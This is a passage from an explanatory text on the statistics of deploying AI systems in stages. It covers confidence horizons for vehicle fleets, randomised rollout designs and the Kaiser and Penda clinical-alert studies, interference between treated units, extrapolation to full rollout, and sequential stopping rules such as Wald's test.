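The table shows why each stage should be a small multiple of the last. With a 90% prior, the worst-case risk of a failure nearly triples, from 2.6% to 7.3%, when the next stage is ten times as long as the first rather than the same length. Larger stages can also allow more failures before anyone reacts. A faulty system with an even chance of passing 1,000 cases would cause an average of about 0.7 failures in the next 1,000, but about 7 in the next 10,000. Splitting those 10,000 cases into several stages would let the operator stop after the first failure, provided that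 staff learn of it before the next stage begins, but it would not reduce the chance of at least one failure.

Missed failures weaken these forecasts too. If monitoring catches a share s of failures, the first stage tests the system as thoroughly as a stage s times as long with perfect monitoring. The operator should therefore divide the planned ratio by s before using the table. If monitoring catches half the failures, a next stage as long as the first belongs in the "2 times" row, and the guarantee drops from 97.4% to 96.0%.

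### Growing a fleet

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) apply this reasoning to the expansion of vehicle fleets. In a process they call *confidence bootstrapping*, limited confidence permits limited operation, and failure-free operation then supports more. The *confidence horizon* is the amount of future operation for which confidence stays at or above a required level. With a prior of 92% and a requirement of 95%, the horizon is five times the amount of operation so far.

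For a fleet of constant size, two clean months therefore justify ten more. A growing fleet reaches its limit sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, starting from none, total exposure grows with the square of time. The fleet may drive five times as much again, which brings its total exposure to six times the present level. It reaches that total when it has been operating for √6, or about 2.45, times as long as it has now. One clean year therefore justifies only about another year and a half.

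A sudden increase in production can sharply shorten the horizon in calendar time. In one example, five vehicles work at a restricted site for 24 months, giving 120 vehicle-months of clean operation and a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. Those five vehicles would take ten years to use it up, but if the factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use it up in about ten months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never drops below 15.4 calendar months.

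Bishop and colleagues think a substantial prior probability of no fault is plausible for vehicles in mines or factories, but not for cars in ordinary traffic, whose driving software relies on machine learning. In a mine or factory, a simple safety monitor might only need to brake for fixed obstacles. A sepsis alert will miss some patients and raise some false alarms, so a hospital could defend such a prior only for a narrow kind of failure, such as sending a message about the wrong patient.

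For a more complex system, an assessor can claim instead that the failure rate is probably below some very low limit. Bishop and colleagues consider a test fleet whose assessor is 80% confident that it will have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. If the operator requires 90% confidence that each period will pass without an accident, the fleet can drive up to three times as much in the next period as it has already driven safely in total. The operator can run one car for a month, three in the next month and nine in the third. After those 13 vehicle-months without an accident, nine cars could run for a further 4.3 months.

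This shortcut is valid only while even a safe fleet is unlikely to have had an accident. At one accident per 100 million kilometres, a fleet has about a 10% chance of at least one accident in its first 10 million kilometres, and a 50% chance by 70 million. Under the no-fault model, a single accident removes all confidence. This is reasonable very early on but far too harsh for a large fleet. Once there have been many accidents, ordinary accident statistics can be used instead. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover the period in between, when a safe fleet has had a few accidents and an unsafe one may have been lucky.

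Zhao and colleagues use a prior that can accommodate failures, and apply it to the RAND target. Their assessor is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, all the remaining 10% sits just above the human death rate. The odds that the car meets the target are then 9 to 1 before the road test and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Clean miles multiply the odds, and the required factor of 19/9 takes

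ln(19/9) / (0.99 × 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

An assessor with only 10% confidence at the start needs 476 million miles, more than the 275 million that RAND calculated. Deaths also raise the required mileage more under the conservative method. If there were 43 deaths, the strongly confident assessor would need about 79 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method.

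### A new city, season or software version

How much a clean record in one place counts in another depends on how confident the assessor is that the new place is no more dangerous. Suppose the car has driven the 69 million clean miles and its operator moves it to a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, no further testing is necessary. Zhao and colleagues find that the car needs about 19 million clean miles in the new city if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. The same calculation applies to a software update that engineers believe has made the car no less safe.

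Even with a good record in the first city, the car needs more miles in the second than the 69 million it needed in the first. This is because the assessor began in the first city with 90% confidence that the car was very safe, but has assumed only that the second city is probably no worse. A longer record in the first city can even increase the number of miles required, because it could also mean that the first city was unusually easy. An assessor who has separate reasons to expect safety in the second city should include them in the prior.

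*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence from one setting can support a safety claim in another. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. An assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. To support a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 scenarios, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates, because that evidence cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. The numbers are illustrative, and the short paper omits the proof. It also assumes that the car stays the same, but operators often update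 an AI system when they expand its use.

Another approach, used in *CUBICS* (2026), is to keep a separate failure probability for each driving situation. Suppose a car completes 9,000 trips by day and 1,000 by night without a failure. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for that mixture of trips. But if the car is dangerous only at night, its night-time failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. A new service with half its trips at night could then fail 0.15% of the time, five times the original bound. Keeping separate probabilities protects the operator only against differences that someone has recorded. The operator can't sort trips by a difference in the hidden state, such as how worn the road markings are.

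### What the log leaves out

Operators often record that a system failed but not how. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study this for a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous movement.

Omitting the type of failure from the log makes no difference until a failure occurs, but after a single failure it can make a very large one. In one scenario, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. If the log gives the type of failure, the assessor needs roughly 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the log omits the type, the calculation requires only about a thousandth as many. With a weaker prior and a known type, no number of correct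 decisions would restore that confidence.

The gap arises because almost all of a good monitor's mistakes might be of one kind. A mistake of another kind would then be strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred lacks this evidence, so a method designed to be cautious gives an answer that is too optimistic. A hospital can easily avoid the problem by recording whether each failure was a missed patient, a false alarm or a message to the wrong person.

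Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when successive decisions are not independent, though they do not model unnoticed failures or records that give the wrong type. In their example, clean decisions at first raise the assessor's confidence, but after a very long run they begin to lower it, because an unreliable monitor could produce the same run if conditions stayed easy throughout. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, warn that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence, since even favourable results will eventually reduce it. An operator who wants to use a long run as evidence therefore has to show that conditions varied during it.

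### Where the prior comes from

One objection to these calculations is that the 90% prior has no adequate basis. The people who supply it often want the system to go ahead, and expensive checking has missed serious faults before. Bishop and colleagues (2022) note that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Past experience could support the prior, but by the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 comparable systems, none with a serious fault, to put the chance of a fault below 10%. A new kind of AI system may not have that many comparable predecessors.

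The defenders reply that nobody can avoid having a prior. A hospital that starts a first stage already trusts the system to some degree, and a stated number at least allows others to challenge it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much depends on the doubt that safety claims usually leave out. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and that if they are wrong it fails at most once in a thousand. The upper bound on the risk at the next use is

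0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000. This is ten thousand times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Further work to improve the claimed rate would hardly affect the early risk, whereas work that made the claim less likely to be wrong would reduce it directly. They suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and by how much. The Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant are their examples of how badly such claims can fail.

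This reply is a good reason to state a prior, but it does not show that any particular prior is correct. The guarantee is conservative only if the assessor has judged the starting confidence properly. Salako and Muhammad recommend structured interviews with experts and repeating the calculation with every prior that informed people would defend. If the decision is the same each time, the exact prior does not matter, but often the decision will differ. According to the figures in Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who wants to be 95% confident of a clean next stage can accept one three times as long as the first with a 90% prior, but only a fifth as long with a 50% prior.

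## Learning cause and effect from the rollout

Even if the first stage turns up no problems, it takes a comparison group to tell whether patients fare better with the sepsis alert than without it. A staged rollout provides one because some wards get the alert before others, but the comparison is fair only if the order is random. If the keenest wards volunteer to go first, they may also have the most experienced nurses, and nobody could tell whether a lower death rate came from the alert or the nurses.

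Random assignment balances even unrecorded factors, on average. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients with an infection, unrecorded severity made a helpful drug look harmful. If a coin toss had decided who got the drug, each group would have contained about 500 severe and 500 mild patients. About 175 of the 1,000 treated patients would have died, compared with about 250 of the 1,000 untreated, matching the true rates of 17.5% and 25%. A coin toss can still divide patients unevenly, but statisticians can calculate how large the resulting error is likely to be. Here the margin is 3.6 percentage points either side of the 7.5-point difference.

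### Randomising people, sites or hours

Operators can randomise a rollout in several ways, depending on what they are able to switch on separately:

| Design | What chance decides | Unrecorded differences it handles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-level assignment | Which patients, clinicians or accounts get the system | Differences between individuals | People in the two groups may affect each other |
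| Stepped wedge | The order in which sites switch over, until all have the system | Lasting differences between sites, and changes over time that all sites share | Few sites, and effects that build up slowly |
| Switchback | The hours or days when the whole site runs the system | Differences between one city or grid and another | Effects that outlast a block of time |

User-level assignment usually gives the most precise answer, but it works badly on a hospital ward because a nurse who learns from an alert about one patient will apply the lesson to the comparison patient in the next bed. Hospitals therefore often randomise whole wards or clinicians. This reduces precision, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity as the share of all variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With m patients per ward and a correlation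 of r, a trial of n patients is about as precise as one with n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent patients. For 1,000 patients on ten wards and a correlation of only 0.02, that is 1,000/2.98, or about 336.

In a *stepped wedge*, every ward starts without the alert and the wards switch over one after another in random order. Here are death rates for two wards, of which only ward A has switched by the second month:

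| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 10% | 8% (with alert) |
| Ward B | 6% | 5% |

Comparing the wards in month 2 makes the alert look harmful, because ward A has sicker patients. Ward A improved by 2 points after it got the alert, but ward B improved by 1 point without it, perhaps because winter ended. Subtracting ward B's change from ward A's leaves an improvement of 1 point. This estimate assumes that the two wards would have changed equally without the alert. If wards get the alert in random order, the assumption holds on average over many wards, though it may be badly wrong for any two.

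Effects that build slowly can distort comparisons later in the rollout. If ward B switches in month 3, its rate might fall from 5% to 4% because of the alert, while ward A's falls from 8% to 7% because its staff have become better at responding to the alert. An analyst who used ward A as the comparison would find no effect, although the alert had helped both wards. The analysis has to allow for how long each ward has had the system, which requires data from more wards and more months.

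Researchers also have to choose an outcome common enough to measure. *Dynamic Electronic Tracking and Escalation to reduce Critical care Transfers (DETECT)*, the protocol for a stepped-wedge study of electronic monitoring in a children's hospital, notes that deaths are much rarer among children in hospital than among adults. It favours counting "critical deterioration events", which earlier research linked to a 13-fold higher risk of death. Counting these events makes the study feasible, but they are only a proxy for deaths.

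A *switchback* suits a system whose parts all share one state. An AI controller for a city's traffic signals changes the traffic on every street, so no group of drivers in the city can go without it. The city can instead run the controller in randomly chosen blocks of time and the old signal plan in the others. Suppose that the controller would eventually shorten the average journey by 10 minutes, but that traffic adjusts gradually, covering half the remaining distance to its new level in each hour after a switch. With readings at the end of every hour, the expected results of a four-week trial are:

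| Block length | Number of blocks | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 672 | 5.0 minutes |
| 4 hours | 168 | 7.7 minutes |
| 8 hours | 84 | 8.8 minutes |
| 8 hours, ignoring the first 3 | 84 | 9.8 minutes |

Longer blocks reduce the bias, but there are then fewer of them, so chance is less likely to balance out rain, roadworks and football matches. The city also needs some idea of how quickly traffic adjusts before it can choose the length, which is one of the things it does not know.

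The delay may be harder to see when people make decisions over several days. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who sees a product while one recommendation algorithm is running and buys it after the site has switched to another, so the sale counts towards the wrong algorithm.

### Kaiser Permanente's staggered alert

Hospitals have seldom published what happened after they switched on an alert. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of 46 publications from 2008 to 2020, found only a few that gave detailed results of putting such a tool into use.

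The largest early exception came from Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, which introduced an alert for deteriorating patients at 19 hospitals in northern California at different times between August 2016 and February 2019. Remote nurses reviewed the records of flagged patients and contacted the hospital's rapid-response team when necessary. In a 2020 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold while the system was running with 28,462 in which a patient reached it before the hospital had the system. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other conditions, patients with the alert were 16% less likely to die within 30 days. Allowing for chance, the reduction was between 10% and 22%.

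The comparison used only patients whom the model would have flagged, so it estimates ρ, the factor by which responding to an alert changes a flagged patient's risk. Kaiser's estimate was 0.84. It depends on the statistical adjustment capturing the important differences between the two groups. Because every hospital moved from no alerts to alerts, the comparison patients tended to come from earlier months, and other improvements in care over those years could account for part of the result. The estimate also covers the whole programme, so a hospital that bought the prediction model without the remote nurses could not expect the same benefit.

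### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for optional advice, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Clinicians can still ignore the advice.

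*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a rollout from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to have the tool. The analysis covered 20,589 visits to the 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to the 49 without it. The tool ran in shadow mode for the clinicians without access, so Penda knew which alerts they would have received.

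Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. After a month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts than among those who could not. Penda reviewed the alerts, judged them generally sound, and concluded that clinicians were not acting on them. It then introduced coaching and showed each clinician how they ranked against colleagues, and the share fell substantially.

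A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with access. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, which implies that roughly 55% of visits without the tool had treatment errors, compared with 48% of visits with it.

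These results reflect the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, since only clinicians with the tool were coached on using it. The raters also saw only the written notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was, even to raters who don't know the tool exists. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain that difference, and fewer than four in ten patients answered.

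*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The trial enrolled patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

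The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread so unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics where most patients are in the AI group, that group's overall failure rate can be higher even if the tool helps at every clinic. The adjustment accounts for this by comparing clinicians within each clinic, but a result that changes direction when adjusted is weak evidence of a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest. They estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

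The trial confirmed that the tool improved the notes. Experts were considerably more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases and ignored it in 232. Penda added no incentives to follow the tool during the trial, which may be one reason better advice did not measurably improve patients' health. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare usefully, with 14 patients affected in the AI group and 17 in the other. Detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

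Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could pass on what they had learned, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. Korom and colleagues had evidence that clinicians learned from the tool. During the earlier rollout, the share of visits in which the tool's initial response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, apparently because they had begun to avoid the mistakes. The same learning would have spoiled a switchback, because clinicians would have continued to apply what they had learned during the hours when the tool was off.

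### When treating one unit affects another

*Interference* occurs when treating one unit changes the outcome of another, as when clinicians pass lessons to colleagues. Randomisation alone does not remove it. At Penda, the tool's response time rose sharply with the number of simultaneous requests, so each clinician who used it slowed it down for the others. Testing before launch had not revealed the problem, and engineers had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time back under three seconds.

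Interference can make a useless system look valuable. Imagine that an alert does nothing except move patients up the queue for a hospital's single rapid-response team. Before the rollout, patients wait 60 minutes on average. When half of them are covered, those with the alert wait 40 minutes on average and the others 80, so even a randomised comparison shows waits 40 minutes shorter with the alert. Once all patients have the alert, they wait 60 minutes on average, just as they did before the rollout.

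The decision to expand depends on the *total treatment effect*, the difference between the average outcome if everyone had the system and the average if nobody did. A comparison within a partial rollout can have the opposite sign. Consider an online marketplace in which each seller has one close rival, and an AI advertising tool that finds new customers. A seller earns $10,000 a month without the tool and $11,000 if they have it and their rival does not. If both have it, they bid against each other for the same advertisements, and each earns $9,500. When the marketplace gives the tool to a random share of sellers, average earnings in thousands of dollars are:

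| Share with the tool | Sellers with it | Sellers without it | Difference | All sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| 10% | 10.85 | 10 | 0.85 | 10.085 |
| 20% | 10.70 | 10 | 0.70 | 10.14 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 10 | 0.25 | 10.125 |
| 100% | 9.50 | – | – | 9.5 |

At every partial stage, sellers with the tool do better than those without it, yet giving it to everyone leaves the average seller $500 a month worse off. The values in the difference column shrink as the tool spreads, which is a warning sign because they would stay about the same without interference.

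LinkedIn saw a similar decline in one of its marketplace experiments. Han, Li and colleagues (2023) turned the observation into a formal test in *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*. They explain that as more people get a new feature, competition usually shrinks the measured difference, while social influence usually increases it because people copy their friends.

The test needs two stages of a rollout and a guess about how interference might travel, such as the number of a seller's competitors who have the tool. It works as follows:

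1. Choose at random a set of sellers whose own treatment did not change between the stages, so that their own treatment cannot explain a change in their earnings.
2. Measure how strongly those changes in earnings are associated with the number of treated competitors.
3. Shuffle the treatment histories of all the other sellers among themselves, recount each chosen seller's treated competitors, and measure the association again. Repeat this many times.

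Without interference, it does not matter which competitors had the tool, so the real association should look like the shuffled ones. If only 19 of 999 shuffles produce an association at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 19)/(1 + 999), or 0.02, which is fairly strong evidence of interference. A wrong guess about the route makes real interference easier to miss but does not cause extra false alarms. Han and colleagues also offer a simpler and more sensitive test that compares the measured differences between stages, but it assumes that the passage of time affects all sellers equally. LinkedIn uses these methods to screen all its marketplace experiments. After a positive result, the company knows to redesign the experiment, but it does not know what would happen at full rollout.

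AI systems that keep learning can interfere with each other through their training data. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a large recommendation platform, in which one algorithm began to recommend more recent content. Nobody had changed the other algorithm, but its users also started to consume more recent content because both algorithms learned from the same data.

When two algorithms learn from shared data, a comparison between them can favour the worse one. An algorithm that always recommends whatever has worked best so far may settle on a mediocre choice and never find a better one. If it runs beside an algorithm that tries new things, it learns from the other's results without making the failed attempts itself. It can then win the comparison but perform much worse once it gets all the traffic. Li and colleagues suggest watching the average result across all users as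 the company shifts traffic towards the apparent winner. If that average gets worse, the comparison has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

Operators often have to choose a design before they know which kind of interference to expect. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) scores six designs by their worst result over a range of plausible interference mechanisms. User-level assignment scored best for one public dataset, switchbacks for another and randomised clusters for a third. Shekhar and Howard simulated the interference and set the weights for bias, precision and cost themselves, so the results support the general conclusion that no single design suits every case more strongly than they support the choice for each dataset.

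### Extrapolating to full rollout

The early stages of a rollout contain some information about full deployment. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, show how to use it without knowing who affects whom. In their example, a LinkedIn experiment gives a new feature to 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of users over five days. The experimenter can assign each user a random number between 0 and 1 at the start and give them the feature once the target share reaches that number. The users with the feature are then a random sample at every stage, and none of them lose it later.

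Their method rests on an assumption about how people's treatments combine. In the marketplace, a seller's earnings depend on their own treatment and on whether they and their rival are both treated. If the treated share is x, a given seller has the tool with probability x, and a given pair both have it with probability x². Average earnings over all sellers are therefore

F(x) = 10 + x − 1.5x².

More generally, if people's treatments affect outcomes only in combinations of up to β people, the average outcome is a polynomial of degree β in the treated share. Determining that polynomial takes β + 1 readings, including one before the rollout begins. The operator does not need to know which sellers are rivals, because averaging over the whole population removes their identities.

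For the marketplace, β is 2, and the readings at 0%, 10% and 20% are 10, 10.085 and 10.14. The formula above is the only quadratic through these points. It peaks when a third of sellers have the tool, falls back to 10 at two thirds and gives 9.5 at 100%. An operator who saw earnings rise at both stages and extended a straight line through the first and last readings would have expected 10.7 at 100%.

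The weakness is sensitivity to error. Combining the algebra into one step, the estimated total effect is

35 × F(0) − 80 × F(0.1) + 45 × F(0.2) = 350 − 806.8 + 456.3 = −0.5.

The large weights multiply any mistake in the readings. If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the estimate is

0.01 × √(35² + 80² + 45²) ≈ 0.98,

almost twice the size of the effect. The marketplace would know each average to within a tenth of a percent or so and still be unable to tell whether the tool helps or harms. Bringing the error down to 0.25, half the size of the effect, would take about 15 times as much data. Outside events matter just as much. A holiday that raised the last reading by 0.01 would shift the estimate by 0.45 and hide nearly all the loss.

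Treating more sellers reduces the error in the estimate far more than measuring the same sellers more precisely. With readings at 0%, 25% and 50%, the same measurement errors of 0.01 would give an error of only about 0.10 in the estimate, but half the sellers would then be using a tool that may harm them. More complicated interactions increase the error. If β were 3, four evenly spaced readings up to 20% would give an error of about 18.

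Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2025) propose a remedy in *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference*. The marketplace first selects 40% of sellers, then gives the tool to a quarter of them and later to half. The tool still reaches only 20% of all sellers, but the extrapolation now starts from a treated share of 50% within the selected group. The weights fall to 5, −20 and 15, and the error falls to about 0.25.

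The more precise method is biased. If the marketplace selects sellers individually, a selected seller's rival has only a 40% chance of being in the group, so the method misses much of the harm from competition. The readings would still be 10.085 and 10.14, because a random 10% and then 20% of all sellers have the tool either way, but the smaller weights turn them into an estimated gain of 0.4 instead of a loss of 0.5. Selecting rivals in pairs would remove the bias, but the marketplace would have to know who competes with whom. Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues found in simulations that accepting some bias is worthwhile when people interact in larger combinations, because the original method's errors are then so large.

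### Thresholds and saturation

The formula works only if small combinations of people account for all the interference. Cortez and colleagues note that their assumption generally excludes *threshold* effects, which appear once enough of a person's contacts are treated, and *saturation*, where further treated contacts make no difference. Both depend on how many of a person's contacts are treated, so β would have to be as large as the number of contacts.

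Suppose each person in a system has 20 contacts, starts at 10 points, and drops to 5 once at least half of their contacts are treated. When the operator has treated a random 20% of people, only about one person in 400 has reached that threshold, and the average has fallen by 0.013 points. Even with exact measurements of the average at 0%, 10% and 20%, a quadratic fit predicts a loss of about 0.6 points at full rollout, when the true loss is 5.

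The error can be far larger when the effect saturates. Suppose instead that each person gains 1 point as soon as any of their 20 contacts is treated. At 10% exposure, 88% of people have the gain, and at 20% nearly 99% do. The quadratic extrapolates this levelling off into a steep decline and predicts a loss of about 26 points at full rollout, when the actual result would be a gain of 1.

An extra stage can expose such failures. In the threshold example, the quadratic fitted to the first three readings predicts an average of 9.96 at 30% exposure, but the true average is 9.76, a gap twenty times a measurement error of 0.01. Operators can write down a prediction before each expansion and treat a clear miss as a reason to distrust the forecast for full rollout. A good match is weaker evidence for trusting the forecast, particularly if the threshold applies to the whole system. If a response team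 copes easily until half the wards have the alert, results at 30% won't show what will happen at 60%.

Choosing β requires a judgement about causal structure. The estimator takes β as an input, and Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues leave how to determine it to future research.

### Tests on live experiments

Cortez and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. Researchers at Amazon and Stanford have since tested a related method, *causal message passing*, on live experiments. Like the estimator, it needs no map of who affects whom, but it uses how outcomes change over time. An analyst summarises the outcomes and the treated share in each period, fits a rule that predicts one period from the last, and runs the rule forward twice, once with everyone treated and once with nobody treated.

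Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference*, explain why a randomized rollout can reveal effects that spread through connections nobody has mapped. If researchers tell randomly chosen people about the benefits of exercise, some of those people will tell their friends. Choosing the people at random therefore also randomly samples the friendships through which the information travels, and the pattern of changes over the following days reflects those friendships. The approach fails if outcomes have a strong trend of their own, or if the treatment changes who influences whom.

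Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, applied causal message passing to two experiments on a service platform, with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants on the supply side, such as drivers in a ride-hailing service. For three measures in each experiment, they compared its results with those of a method that uses the record of who served whom. The two methods agreed on the sign of the effect in all six cases and on its statistical significance in three. A basic analysis that ignored interference gave the opposite sign from both methods in four of the six.

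In the larger experiment, the basic analysis showed no significant effect on the platform's main measure, but the other two methods showed a significant deterioration. This disagreement could have changed a launch decision.

Nobody knows the true effects in these experiments, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer would be. The method that used the service records found a statistically significant effect in only one of the six cases, so most of the matching signs belong to effects that may be close to zero. For confidentiality, Tan and colleagues publish only the signs and significance of the effects, so an operator cannot learn from them how far a forecast of full rollout might miss. To measure that, a platform would have to record its forecast at a partial stage, complete the rollout and compare the forecast with the result.

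## Deciding when to expand, hold or withdraw

After each week's results from a rollout, the operator can expand the system, hold it at its present size or withdraw it. A rule written beforehand makes hope and impatience less likely to influence that decision. Many cancer trials once ran without such a rule. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a survey in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed their results during the trial, most often every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

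### Why repeated looks mislead

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level assumes that someone looks at the results once. If the new system makes no difference, that single look has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Every further look gives chance another opportunity. If each of five looks used fresh patients, at least one would raise a false alarm about 23% of the time. Successive looks at a growing set of results share most of their patients, so the risk rises more slowly, but Pocock's figures show that it still rises a long way:

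| Number of looks | Risk of a false alarm if each look uses the 5% level | Level to use at each look to keep the overall risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | – |

Someone who keeps testing the data indefinitely will eventually get a statistically significant result even if the system has no effect, as *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (2017) also points out.

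The last column is Pocock's remedy, a *group sequential design*. He illustrates it with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, supposing five analyses as the results accumulate. The shares of patients whose tumours shrank differed by 24 percentage points at the first analysis, 2 at the third and 18 at the last. The final difference would have passed an ordinary 5% test but did not meet the 1.58% level needed with five analyses, so Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive. He also advised some secrecy about interim results, because an interesting difference can change how doctors behave for the rest of the trial.

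The design requires the operator to decide in advance how many times to look at the results. A hospital with a monthly safety meeting can do that, but an online service that receives results every minute needs a test that stays valid whenever someone looks.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald published such a test during the Second World War (Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*). Suppose the hospital will accept a sepsis alert that causes a failure in 1% of patients but not one that causes a failure in 2%. It wants at most about a 5% risk of withdrawing the first kind and a 5% risk of expanding the second. Staff keep a running total that starts at zero, and after each patient they add the logarithm of how much likelier the outcome is at 2% than at 1%:

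failure: ln(0.02 / 0.01) = +0.693

success: ln(0.98 / 0.99) = −0.01015

The hospital withdraws the alert if the total reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, and may expand it if the total reaches −2.94. Between these limits, the alert stays on the same wards and staff keep counting.

About 290 successes in a row permit expansion. Four failures cannot stop the alert, however early they come, because they add only 2.77. Five can, if they all come within the first 56 patients. Each failure sets expansion back by 69 patients:

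| Failures so far | Withdraw if they all occur within | Expand if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 291 patients |
| 1 | – | 360 |
| 2 | – | 429 |
| 5 | 56 patients | 637 |
| 10 | 402 | 983 |

Checking the results constantly does not invalidate the test, because any series of results that reaches the upper limit is at least 19 times as likely from a 2% system as from a 1% system. A 2% system's chance of ever reaching the limit cannot exceed 100%, so a 1% system's chance cannot exceed one in 19, or about 5%. Coad's *Topics in the Design of Experiments* (2020) gives the proof, along with formulas for the average number of patients the test needs. Here that average is about 850 if the true rate is 1% and about 680 if it is 2%. A single test at the end, with the same risks of error, would need roughly 1,550. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error risks can have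 a lower average at either rate.

The saving is smaller when the true failure rate lies between the two rates. At a failure rate of 1.44%, the total does not tend to drift either way, so the test takes about 1,230 patients on average and is about equally likely to end in expansion or withdrawal. Some runs last much longer, which is a reason to set a maximum length for the stage as well.

Missed failures distort the decision more than chance does. If monitoring catches only half of all failures, an alert that fails 2% of patients looks like one that fails 1%, and Wald's test will approve it 95% of the time. The hospital therefore needs to use its audits to estimate what share of failures it catches before it chooses the two failure rates that the test compares.

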